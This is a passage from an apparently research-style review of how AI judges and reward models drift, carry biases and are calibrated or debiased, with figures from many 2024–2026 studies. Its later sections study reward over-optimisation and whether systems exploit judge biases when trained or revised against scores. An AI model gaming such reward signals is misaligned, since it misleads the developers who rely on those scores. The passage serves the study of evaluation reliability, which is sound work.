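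They then scored the 220 other proposals, on which the newer model was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations and disagreement at the pass mark was 33%. The change measured on the anchors was of the right kind but too small. Converting the old scores with a rising curve fitted to the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%.

That drop from 33% to 19% is encouraging, but the researchers hadn't planned to measure it and calculated it afterwards. They had planned to test whether calibration would improve the choice of the top 30%, which a rising curve can't do.

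The question about order may be too strict to be useful. It leaves no margin for chance, and it would have led to rescoring in every case where the researchers reported repeat runs. For Qwen, τ was 0.61 between versions, against 0.70 and 0.68 for repeats of the same version. For GPT, it was 0.85 between versions on the anchors, against 0.89 and 0.92 for repeats. Yet Zhang and Yang treated both pairs as suitable for calibration. They had checked the GPT pair only for lost resolution and for disagreement at the pass mark. The 19% disagreement that remained after calibration suggests that the order had changed somewhat too, although some of that disagreement must be random error.

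Rescoring is often so cheap that the distinction hardly matters. GPT-5.1 cost about $0.0035 per verdict in the length-bias study by Xu and colleagues, and at that price rescoring 10,000 stored answers would cost $35. Calibration is more useful when the old answers are no longer available or there are too many to rescore.

The developer also has to refit any correction that moves the judge's scores towards human opinion. This doesn't require new human labels, because the trusted labels in the calibration set describe the answers and remain valid when the judge changes. The new judge only has to score those same answers.

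### Did the judge change, or the system?

An audit works when the developer knows that a change is coming. If a product's scores start to fall unexpectedly, the product may have got worse, or someone may have changed the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell these apart. This is a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

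In ordinary monitoring, a cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality seems to have dropped. Li adds a second alarm for the stronger judge. Before monitoring starts, the developer records how far that judge's scores differ from the human labels on 200 answers, called anchors. During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every five ordinary answers.

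It is hard to decide when the scores have moved far enough to show that the evaluator has changed. A common approach is to run a z-test, a standard check for a difference between averages, each time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so twenty independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. When Li tried repeated z-tests on the most recent anchor scores, they raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

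Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new anchor that the judge has become harsher:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap)]

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the stake's expected value stays at 1. The chance that fair bets ever turn 1 into 100 is at most 1 in 100, however many are made, so the program can check after every anchor without accumulating false alarms.

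One of Li's two data sets, HelpSteer2, contains chatbot answers that people rated on five qualities. The program makes two bets on each quality, one that the judge has become harsher and one that it has become more lenient, for a total of ten. If the alarm goes off when any bet's stake reaches 100, the chance that any of the ten bets ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%. In the simulation, it was 3%.

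Suppose the starting gap is 0.50, λ is 1, and a stricter prompt lowers every gap to 0.45. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.05, and it passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 ordinary answers. Small changes therefore take a while to detect, and the alarm for falling quality may go off first. Li's decision rule allows for this:

- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within 300 answers after the quality alarm, blame the judge.
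- If the quality alarm goes off and the anchors stay quiet for the next 300 answers, blame the system.
- If neither alarm goes off, report no change.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and raised most scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on the HelpSteer2 data set. It had little opportunity to attribute it to the system, because a more lenient judge doesn't set off an alarm for falling quality. On a second data set, of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and missed it in the rest.

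A stricter prompt was a harder test, because it lowered most scores and could make a system look worse when it wasn't. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on the summaries. In half of these runs the system had also got worse, but "judge" is still the correct answer under the rule. A developer who gets that answer still has to check the system once the judge is working properly again.

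These results depend on using enough anchors. One test changed the judge artificially and used 50 anchors, a rescoring after every 20 answers and a waiting period of only 50 answers. The method wrongly blamed the system in 48 of 60 runs. The featured set-up costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything, and anchors account for 20 of those 64 percentage points. The program also pools all topics, so it could miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming.

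### When only the material changes

Since the anchors stay the same, they can't reveal errors that a judge makes only on new kinds of material. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this case with customer conversations in German and English. People had rated the chatbot's behaviour for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers put the conversations into streams of 500 turns and abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings after turn 214.

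They used software to rewrite the judge's prompt at intervals, based on the human ratings collected so far, rather than adjusting the judge's scores with a formula. The methods included revising the scoring guidelines and adding rated examples. The next table shows one version of the guideline method with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, on streams where the low ratings came first.

| Turns | Average error with rewritten prompts | Compared with the original prompt |
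|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265, just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after another rewrite | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after the last rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The rewritten prompt had become too specialised. Judging by the figures, the original prompt's error fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.6 when the material changed, so the new material was not harder for the judge. The software had fitted the guidelines to conversations with low ratings, and they did not suit the others. A straight-line corrector can also be fitted too closely to one kind of material.

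By the end, the rewritten prompts again beat the original with both judges and every method the researchers carried forward, though most had a smaller advantage than before the change. Adding examples made some prompts more stable. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the error for one method that added examples stayed between 0.53 and 0.57.

Rewriting the prompt as soon as errors rise works better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule. When the software rewrote the guidelines each time the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But this assumes that a person rates every turn immediately. In practice, people can label only a sample, and a developer who had all those ratings wouldn't need the judge.

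### A weekly check at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine based on such a sample. Netflix uses AI to write short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and AI judges check each one before it can appear. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during a five-week trial.

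Each week, people relabelled about 300 of the explanations. The sample included explanations that the judges had passed immediately, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people reviewed each explanation, and the majority verdict was the trusted label. Netflix then measured how often the judge caught bad explanations, how often it passed good ones, and how often it gave the same reason as people for rejecting one.

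The alarm goes off if, on any of these measures, the judge scores below

average of the human raters − 2 × standard deviation of the human raters

The limit changes with the difficulty of the week's sample, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. An alarm starts an automatic revision of the judge's scoring guidelines. A person has to approve the new guidelines before they go live, and Netflix keeps the previous version in case it needs to restore it.

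A limit based on so few raters can be unreliable. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch at least 80%. If they catch 95%, 85% and 60%, the limit drops to 44%, so a serious decline in the judge can go unnoticed because of one careless rater. A minimum that applies every week would prevent this.

The judge stayed above the limit throughout the trial, including on new titles. This is good evidence that it was stable for five weeks, but it also means the automatic revision has never been tested on a real decline.

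A weekly check detects changes in both the judge and the material but can't distinguish between them, so adding an anchor set would help. If the judge agrees with people less often on new explanations while its scores on the anchors hold steady, the material has probably changed. If its scores on the anchors move as well, the judge has changed.

The reviewers also found problems that the measurements missed. Some explanations met every requirement but were still confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem kept recurring, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines for both the people and the judge. Such a revision changes what counts as a good explanation, so the developer also has to recheck the human labels on any anchor set before relying on it again.

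## Can the bias be removed inside the evaluator instead?

An engineer can improve the sound before computing a correction filter by moving a loudspeaker out of a corner or replacing it, and the filter then needs less gain. A developer can similarly improve a judge by rewriting its instructions, changing the procedure that produces its verdicts, or altering the computation inside the model. Any of these changes makes it a different judge, so the developer has to measure its remaining errors again.

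### Nine strategies and five judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of asking a judge which of two answers is better, with ties allowed. Six of them were:

| Strategy | Procedure | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A short prompt asks for a verdict and a reason | 1 |
| Rubric | The judge also scores both answers on five criteria | 1 |
| Reasoning | The judge works through the comparison before its verdict | 1 |
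| Order swapping | The judge sees both orders, and the result is a tie unless the verdicts agree | 2 |
| Repeated voting | Three calls at different temperatures, majority wins | 3 |
| Combined | Order swapping with a prompt that asks for reasoning and rubric scores | 2 |

The other three used a panel of models from different companies, a reference answer, and a larger combination.

Soumik ran the judges in spring 2025 on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar. People had voted on the MT-Bench pairs. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive. The baseline agreed with people on 58% to 66% of the MT-Bench pairs and 67% to 84% of the LLMBar pairs. The next table shows the change in percentage points, with MT-Bench first and LLMBar second.

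| Judge | Order swapping | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +7.3 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |

On MT-Bench, only the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash stay significant in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for 20 comparisons. With this strategy, Flash did at least as well as Claude for less money, reaching 71.0% at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015.

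Order swapping helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar because it creates ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while most judges called only 3% or 4% ties, so extra ties often matched the human label. On LLMBar, every tie is a mistake. The combined strategy gave Flash 48 more ties and 30 more correct verdicts on MT-Bench, so the extra ties could account for the whole gain. They can't explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

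A judge that reports probabilities can avoid some of this loss. Suppose it gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first. Under the order-swapping rule, this is a tie. Averaging the log-odds for A across the two orders cancels the position bias and gives A a 62% chance.

Higher agreement with people also doesn't mean that a particular bias has shrunk. Soumik showed each judge pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. He measured bias as the share of pairs where the judge preferred the formatted version minus the share where it preferred the prose. The result ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini Pro. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The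 combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for formatting rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning lowered that preference to 0.49, but it also gave GPT-4o, which had almost no length preference (−0.04), a clear preference for longer answers (+0.26). No strategy reduced length bias in all five judges.

### Warning the judge, or making it check itself

A developer who knows which bias to expect can name it in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven biases and three newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4). The researchers either warned the judge beforehand or had it critique its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. The critique improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, and the warning improved them in 13.

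Fake citations were the exception. Yin and colleagues added invented studies and institutions to false answers but not to true ones. Claude chose the true answer 78.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 84.4% after critiquing itself and 90.6% after a warning. Claude's critiques often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the original verdict unbiased. A warning comes before the verdict, so Claude has no earlier judgement to defend.

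One answer in each of these pairs was false, so the test can't show what a warning does when both answers are correct and one is better supported.

### Answers that display their sources

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied that situation in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. Their test, TraceJudgeBench, concerns the source titles, reference numbers and blocks of evidence that many AI systems attach to their answers.

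The researchers began with 200 pairs of answers to questions that require combining several facts. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one repeated its evidence in a block that looked like a citation. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons and called the rest ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. When the researchers added plain padding instead, GPT-5.5 chose the unpadded answer 99.5% of the time, so extra length doesn't explain its preference. Answers with source titles but not the full block still won 58.8% of comparisons.

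A reader might reasonably prefer an answer whose sources are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues count the preference as a bias because the block only repeated evidence already in the answer, but a developer who wants a system to show its sources might disagree. Either way, the effect is large enough to distort comparisons between systems. In a tournament that included two systems with the same full content, GPT-5.5 gave the one with citations 98.2% of the available points and the one without 66.6%.

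Zhao and colleagues then wrote four increasingly strict prompts. In the mildest, they told the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it looked well sourced. In the strictest, they told it to declare a tie whenever both final answers were the same and correct, even if one had better support.

They tested the prompts on 100 pairs in which the cited answer was slightly vaguer than the plain one. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer answer 50.5% of the time. With the mildest warning, that rate fell to 0%, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek. The 50.5% is less serious than it sounds, because both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only one of the 100 pairs and most often saw a tie.

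In another 100 pairs, the difference was real. One question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers said Coahuila, Mexico, but the cited one left out some evidence connecting the Black Seminoles to the people who live there. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the plain answer.

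| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Mild warning | Ignore citation style | Correctness first | Same answer means tie | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 | 96.5 |

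Nearly all the lost decisions became ties. The sharp drop under the strictest prompt is unsurprising, because the judges were following its instructions. The "correctness first" column is better evidence of a side effect, because that prompt explicitly allowed the judge to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude still declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. The size of the effect depends on the material. On 50 pairs of financial calculations, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time under the same prompt, while DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time.

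The results also suggest that developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping at the mildest warning. On these two sets of pairs, it removed every win for the vaguer answer, with a loss of at most 3 points where the difference was real.

### Three meanings of a tie

A rising number of ties can mean that a prompt is working or that it has ruined the judge, depending on the pairs:

- If two answers have the same content, a tie is the right verdict.
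- If people can't agree on a winner or see no difference, as with the slightly vaguer answers, a tie is a fair expression of uncertainty.
- If people consistently prefer one answer, a tie throws away information.

The overall tie rate mixes all three. The strictest prompt would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only pairs with identical content. The judges' extra ties were also not concentrated on the hard cases. Of the real-difference pairs that Claude tied with the "correctness first" prompt, people had also judged only about 12% to be ties.

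Declaring a tie when one answer is better affects the average scores like a lower gain. Suppose one system always gives the better-supported answer, and a tie counts as half a win. Claude with the "correctness first" prompt would award that system 86% of the points instead of 100%. If it declares ties just as often when the other system is better, this is equivalent to a J of about 0.72, and a developer who knew that figure could rescale the averages to correct them. With the strictest prompt, J would be 0.11, and the correction would multiply the noise by nine. No formula could recover which answer was better in a tied pair, or rank the research proposals that Mistral's new version scored identically.

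### Removing the display before judging

The two-step procedure, which Zhao and colleagues call TRACE, removes the citations before the judge compares the answers.

1. A first call turns both answers into forms with the same fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, reference numbers and layout.
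2. A second call compares the two forms without seeing the original answers.

With this procedure, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the comparisons where the answers really differed in quality. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek also declared a tie every time the content was identical, so for them the procedure removed the bias without losing resolution. In GPT-5.5's tournament, the system with citations scored 83.2% and the one without scored 83.0%.

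However, the test favours the procedure, because the researchers made the worse answers by leaving out a piece of support, and the form has a field for missing support. The first call may therefore do much of the judging when it fills in that field, and it might miss a weakness that has no field. An earlier version, which kept only what mattered for correctness, could lose the difference in support along with the citations. The procedure also costs more than five times as much as a single call, at about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons when run on GPT-5.5.

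### Altering the judge's activations

A more direct approach is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading an answer and scoring it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations at every position in the text.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for bias in these lists. They took 4,500 answers and added cues that left the content alone, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. That note lowered Llama's average score from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10, although people rated the answers as equally good with and without it. The researchers then searched for a direction in the activations that corresponded to each bias:

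1. They kept the pairs in which the cue had lowered the score by at least two points.
2. They recorded the activations just before the judge gave its score, once with the cue and once without.
3. They subtracted one list from the other and combined the differences from many pairs into a single direction, v. Averaging is the simplest way to do this. Other methods looked for the boundary that best separated biased activations from ordinary ones.
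4. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations h at one layer, h′ = h + αv, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Clean answers lost points with a positive α, as if they carried the cue, and answers that did carry it regained points with a negative α. For three of the biases, the negative α removed 52% to 62% of the shift in the score distribution, or 45% to 54% on answers that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Having a model rewrite the answers to remove the cue reduced the shift by only 9% to 15%. Random directions of the same strength moved the scores of clean answers between a sixth and an eleventh as far as the bias direction did, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

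*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied a similar method to self-preference. Adding a suitable direction brought a self-preferring judge's choices closer to a fair average, whether or not the judge knew who had written the answers.

These experiments are more useful as evidence of how bias works than as a remedy, and Xu, Li and colleagues describe theirs as a causal probe. They used the negative α only on answers they knew had lost points to a cue. Applied to every answer, it would presumably inflate the scores of clean ones too. A single direction also captured less than half of the variation in how a bias changed the activations, and capturing most of it took three to five. The directions matched only partly between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so each model needs its own. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out judges offered only as an online service.

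The directions may be more useful for flagging unfair scores than for correcting them. Measuring how far an answer's activations lay along these directions helped to predict which answers the judge would mark down unfairly. On three benchmarks excluded from the training data, the predictor ranked a fairly scored answer above an unfairly scored one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an AI model that read only the text. A developer could have people review the flagged answers.

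### Is this a linear correction?

The formula h′ = h + αv adds the same list of numbers for every answer, much as the straight-line corrector adds a constant to every score. But the model's later layers are not linear, so the same addition can change one answer's score by several points and another's hardly at all. Equal changes would have kept the answers in the same order, but in the tests on clean answers, the rank correlation with the original scores was between 0.58 and 0.80 for the three biases. Random directions of the same strength left it at 0.95 or higher.

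Some reward models, which score answers in order to train other models, do allow a linear correction. Their last step is

score = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a direction p by subtracting the average activations of answers without some feature from those of answers with it. It then removes part or all of that direction:

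h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how much of the feature the model detects in the answer, so an answer with more of it gets a larger correction. The score falls by a fixed coefficient, α(w·p), times the measured feature, p·h. Bridge subtracts its covariates in the same way but measures them outside the judge.

*BiasReducer* (2026) instead changes only the weights w in the reward model. Either method can produce the same scores, because removing p from the activations is equivalent to replacing w with w − α(w·p)p.

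Looking inside the model doesn't tell us which part of a preference is a mistake. Suppose a reward model has two activations, one for quality and one for length, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If p points only towards length, removing it leaves weights of 1 and 0, as intended. But if the long answers used to find p were also better, p might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it then leaves weights of 0.4 and −0.3, so the corrected model gives quality less than half its original weight and penalises length. Comparing two versions of the same answer, as Xu, Li and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem, as long as the change between versions doesn't affect quality.

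## Does the correction still work when systems are trained on the corrected score?

An inverse filter doesn't change the loudspeaker it corrects, so the measurement used to design the filter stays valid while the filter is in use. A corrected score can change the AI system it measures, because developers train systems to earn higher scores. They also have a system write many answers and keep the one that scores highest. Both practices favour whatever still raises the corrected score, including biases that nobody has measured.

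### A correction that helps until training goes too far

Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality, plus one point for every 100 words, plus a bonus for a confident tone. The developer has measured the length bonus and subtracts it exactly, but doesn't know about the bonus for confidence.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Confidence bonus | Judge's score | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
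| Careful | 7 | 200 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Padded | 6 | 500 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Overconfident | 5 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Before training, 60% of the system's answers are careful, 38% are padded and 2% are overconfident. In a test on these answers, the correction would seem to work, because it moves the careful answers above the padded ones and goes wrong only on the rare overconfident ones.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. A standard method, which penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour, leads in theory to

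new share ∝ old share × e^(score/T)

where a smaller T means stronger training. The shares below are for training on the corrected score.

| Training | Careful | Padded | Overconfident | Average quality | Average quality if trained on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 38% | 2% | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| T = 1 | 76% | 18% | 7% | 6.69 | 6.17 |
| T = 0.5 | 75% | 6% | 18% | 6.57 | 6.03 |
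| T = 0.25 | 35% | under 1% | 64% | 5.71 | 6.00 |

Weak training on the corrected score improves the answers, but strong training makes them worse than if the developer had never corrected for length, even though the length correction is exact throughout.

Training can also push a corrected feature, such as answer length, outside the calibrated range. For example, a system might learn to write 2,000-word answers when the longest labelled answer had 500 words.

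### Over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with uncorrected reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a language model against each one.

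The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept climbing. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the true reward followed

true reward = d·(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the system's ordinary ones, so it grows with n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the chosen answers are worse than ordinary ones. The researchers derived this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then also fitted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself, the formula d·(a − b·log d) fitted better.

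Ordinary random error would not produce the fall. If the score is quality plus independent bell-curve noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

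### Correcting rewards for length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) removed length bias from reward models without retraining them or collecting labels. Like the label-free corrections described earlier, the method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. It estimates the usual reward at each length using a local regression, which gives most weight to answers of similar length, and subtracts that estimate from each answer's reward. Suppose a 300-word answer gets 4 when the usual reward for that length is 3, and a 100-word answer gets 2.5 when the usual reward is 1. The corrected rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

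The correction, combined with a simple length penalty, raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also trained two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on corrected rewards. Each had written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair. Training on corrected rather than raw rewards raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 points for Gemma.

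So a correction can still work when a system is trained on the corrected score. But choosing among five answers in a single round is mild optimisation, and the win rate wouldn't show whether another feature had increased instead of length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction in the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

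*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested Huang and colleagues' regression under stronger selection, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models went from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. The overall trend partly reflects differences between prompts, so subtracting it can remove the wrong amount within a prompt.

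Across five reward models, answers chosen with corrected rewards won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with answers chosen with raw rewards. The correction helped with two of the models, hurt with two and made no clear difference with the fifth. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the accuracy of one model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, did better. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four of the reward models, but 46.2% with the fifth. It finds the direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, and selection also compares answers to the same prompt. Fein worked on both this method and the test.

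### Shorter answers, more confident errors

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning. For every 100 tokens, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. They trained four copies of the model at each of three penalty sizes, then tested them on TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers to factual questions, and on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
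|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy at its original 56%, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop. The researchers argue that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to mark down anyway.

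The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the damage. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and nobody tested whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Accuracy also varied a lot among the copies with the largest penalty, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalties instead of estimating the reward model's actual length bias, so a penalty of 8 may have been too large.

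They also prove a more general result. No test on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere can distinguish a correction that will work from one that will move the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, a second irrelevant feature such as confidence, and quality, and the correction removes length. After training, the correction has changed the averages by

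change in confidence = −r₁/T and change in quality = −r₂/T

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the untrained system's answers. If longer answers are less confident, r₁ is negative and the correction makes the system more confident. If longer answers are better, the correction lowers quality. These correlations differ between systems, so the same corrected reward can improve one system and harm another.

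Developers therefore need to measure quality and several other features after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none measured enough to show that one bias had been removed without another growing. In five of the 30, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the fall appeared only in the reviewers' own re-tests.

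### Choosing and revising answers with a judge

An AI judge can also guide a system without any training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code. For seven rounds, the same model scored each result from 0 to 100 and listed the errors in it, and the system used the list to revise the table. Kim measured true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing the code with the correct table.

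| | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last version compared with first | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Version with the highest judge's score | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Best version available | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, but the judge rarely identified them. It gave both versions the same score in 49% of the pairs of different versions in the first set and 38% in the second. These scores were uncorrected, but correcting them with a rising calibration curve could not have broken the ties.

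A judge can therefore be useful for comparing systems but poor at choosing between similar answers. Kim cites a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with quality, yet choosing answers by those scores achieved only 21% of the possible improvement.

Kim's results don't show that the system learned to exploit the judge. Much of the harm to the tables seems to have come from needless rewriting. In a comparison on 99 of the financial tables, quality fell just as much when the system received only a general instruction to improve as when it received comments. When it revised without comments, telling it to preserve the table's structure cut the share of severely damaged financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%.

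Zhang and Yang looked for exploitation directly. A separate AI model revised 40 research proposals for six rounds using a judge's comments. It also revised 20 of them using general advice instead. When the judge scored the revised proposals afresh, they had improved by 0.30 standard deviations. Judges from another model family then compared the two kinds of revision. They scored the versions that used the judge's comments 0.06 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.30.

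Zhang and Yang conclude that the data rule out judge-specific gains of 0.26 standard deviations or more, while gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. But a gain that only the original judge rewards would not appear in other judges' scores, so a small difference in those scores doesn't exclude one. Zhang and Yang also checked whether proposals lost more of their gain under another judge when the old and new versions of the original judge had disagreed more about them. The correlation was 0.16, and the data rule out a correlation of 0.41 or more.

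The null result is reassuring for brief revision, but it doesn't contradict the training experiments. A few rounds of rewriting by a model that never learns from its scores apply much less pressure than picking the best of thousands of answers or training a system for 600 steps. Zhang and Yang limit their conclusion to this set-up, in which the judge also kept no memory of earlier rounds.

### Recalibrating during training

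A developer can refit the correction as the system changes, using trusted labels for its latest answers. In the example with three kinds of answer, a random sample of 200 would include about four overconfident answers before training and 37 after training at T = 0.5, so the bias is easier to find after training, when it matters more.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training a new reward model at each of k equal stages. If a and b stay the same and the stage distances add up to d, the final true reward is b·d·log k higher than with a single stage. Four stages would add 1.39·b·d. They had not tested those assumptions, and the formula can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. The loss from random error is part of a, and fresh labels don't remove it.

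Several methods from 2026 update the reward model with fewer resources. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the internal activations of the system as it changes, and reports less over-optimisation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* improves the reward model on the system's current answers. Such updates can keep a reward model suited to new answers, but without new trusted labels they add no outside evidence about which of its preferences are mistakes.

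*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for unknown biases instead. It found six likely biases from 50 pairs of answers, and retraining against them made the reward models more robust. Repeating the search during training could catch a growing bias early.

Recalibration can also go wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six attempts to make a judge of code quality agree with experts on 54 software projects. Stricter definitions and extra checks produced no large improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 points, but only to 52%. The tuning had also fitted the judge to a subset of ten cases instead of to expert opinion in general.

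### A separate judge for the final test

Another safeguard is to keep one judge out of training and use it only at the end, because it may disagree with the judge used in training. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of running seven conversational models, six of which had been trained on a judge's scores. That judge preferred the new, continuous mode for all seven, by up to 8.4%, while a judge from another model family preferred the old mode for all seven. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

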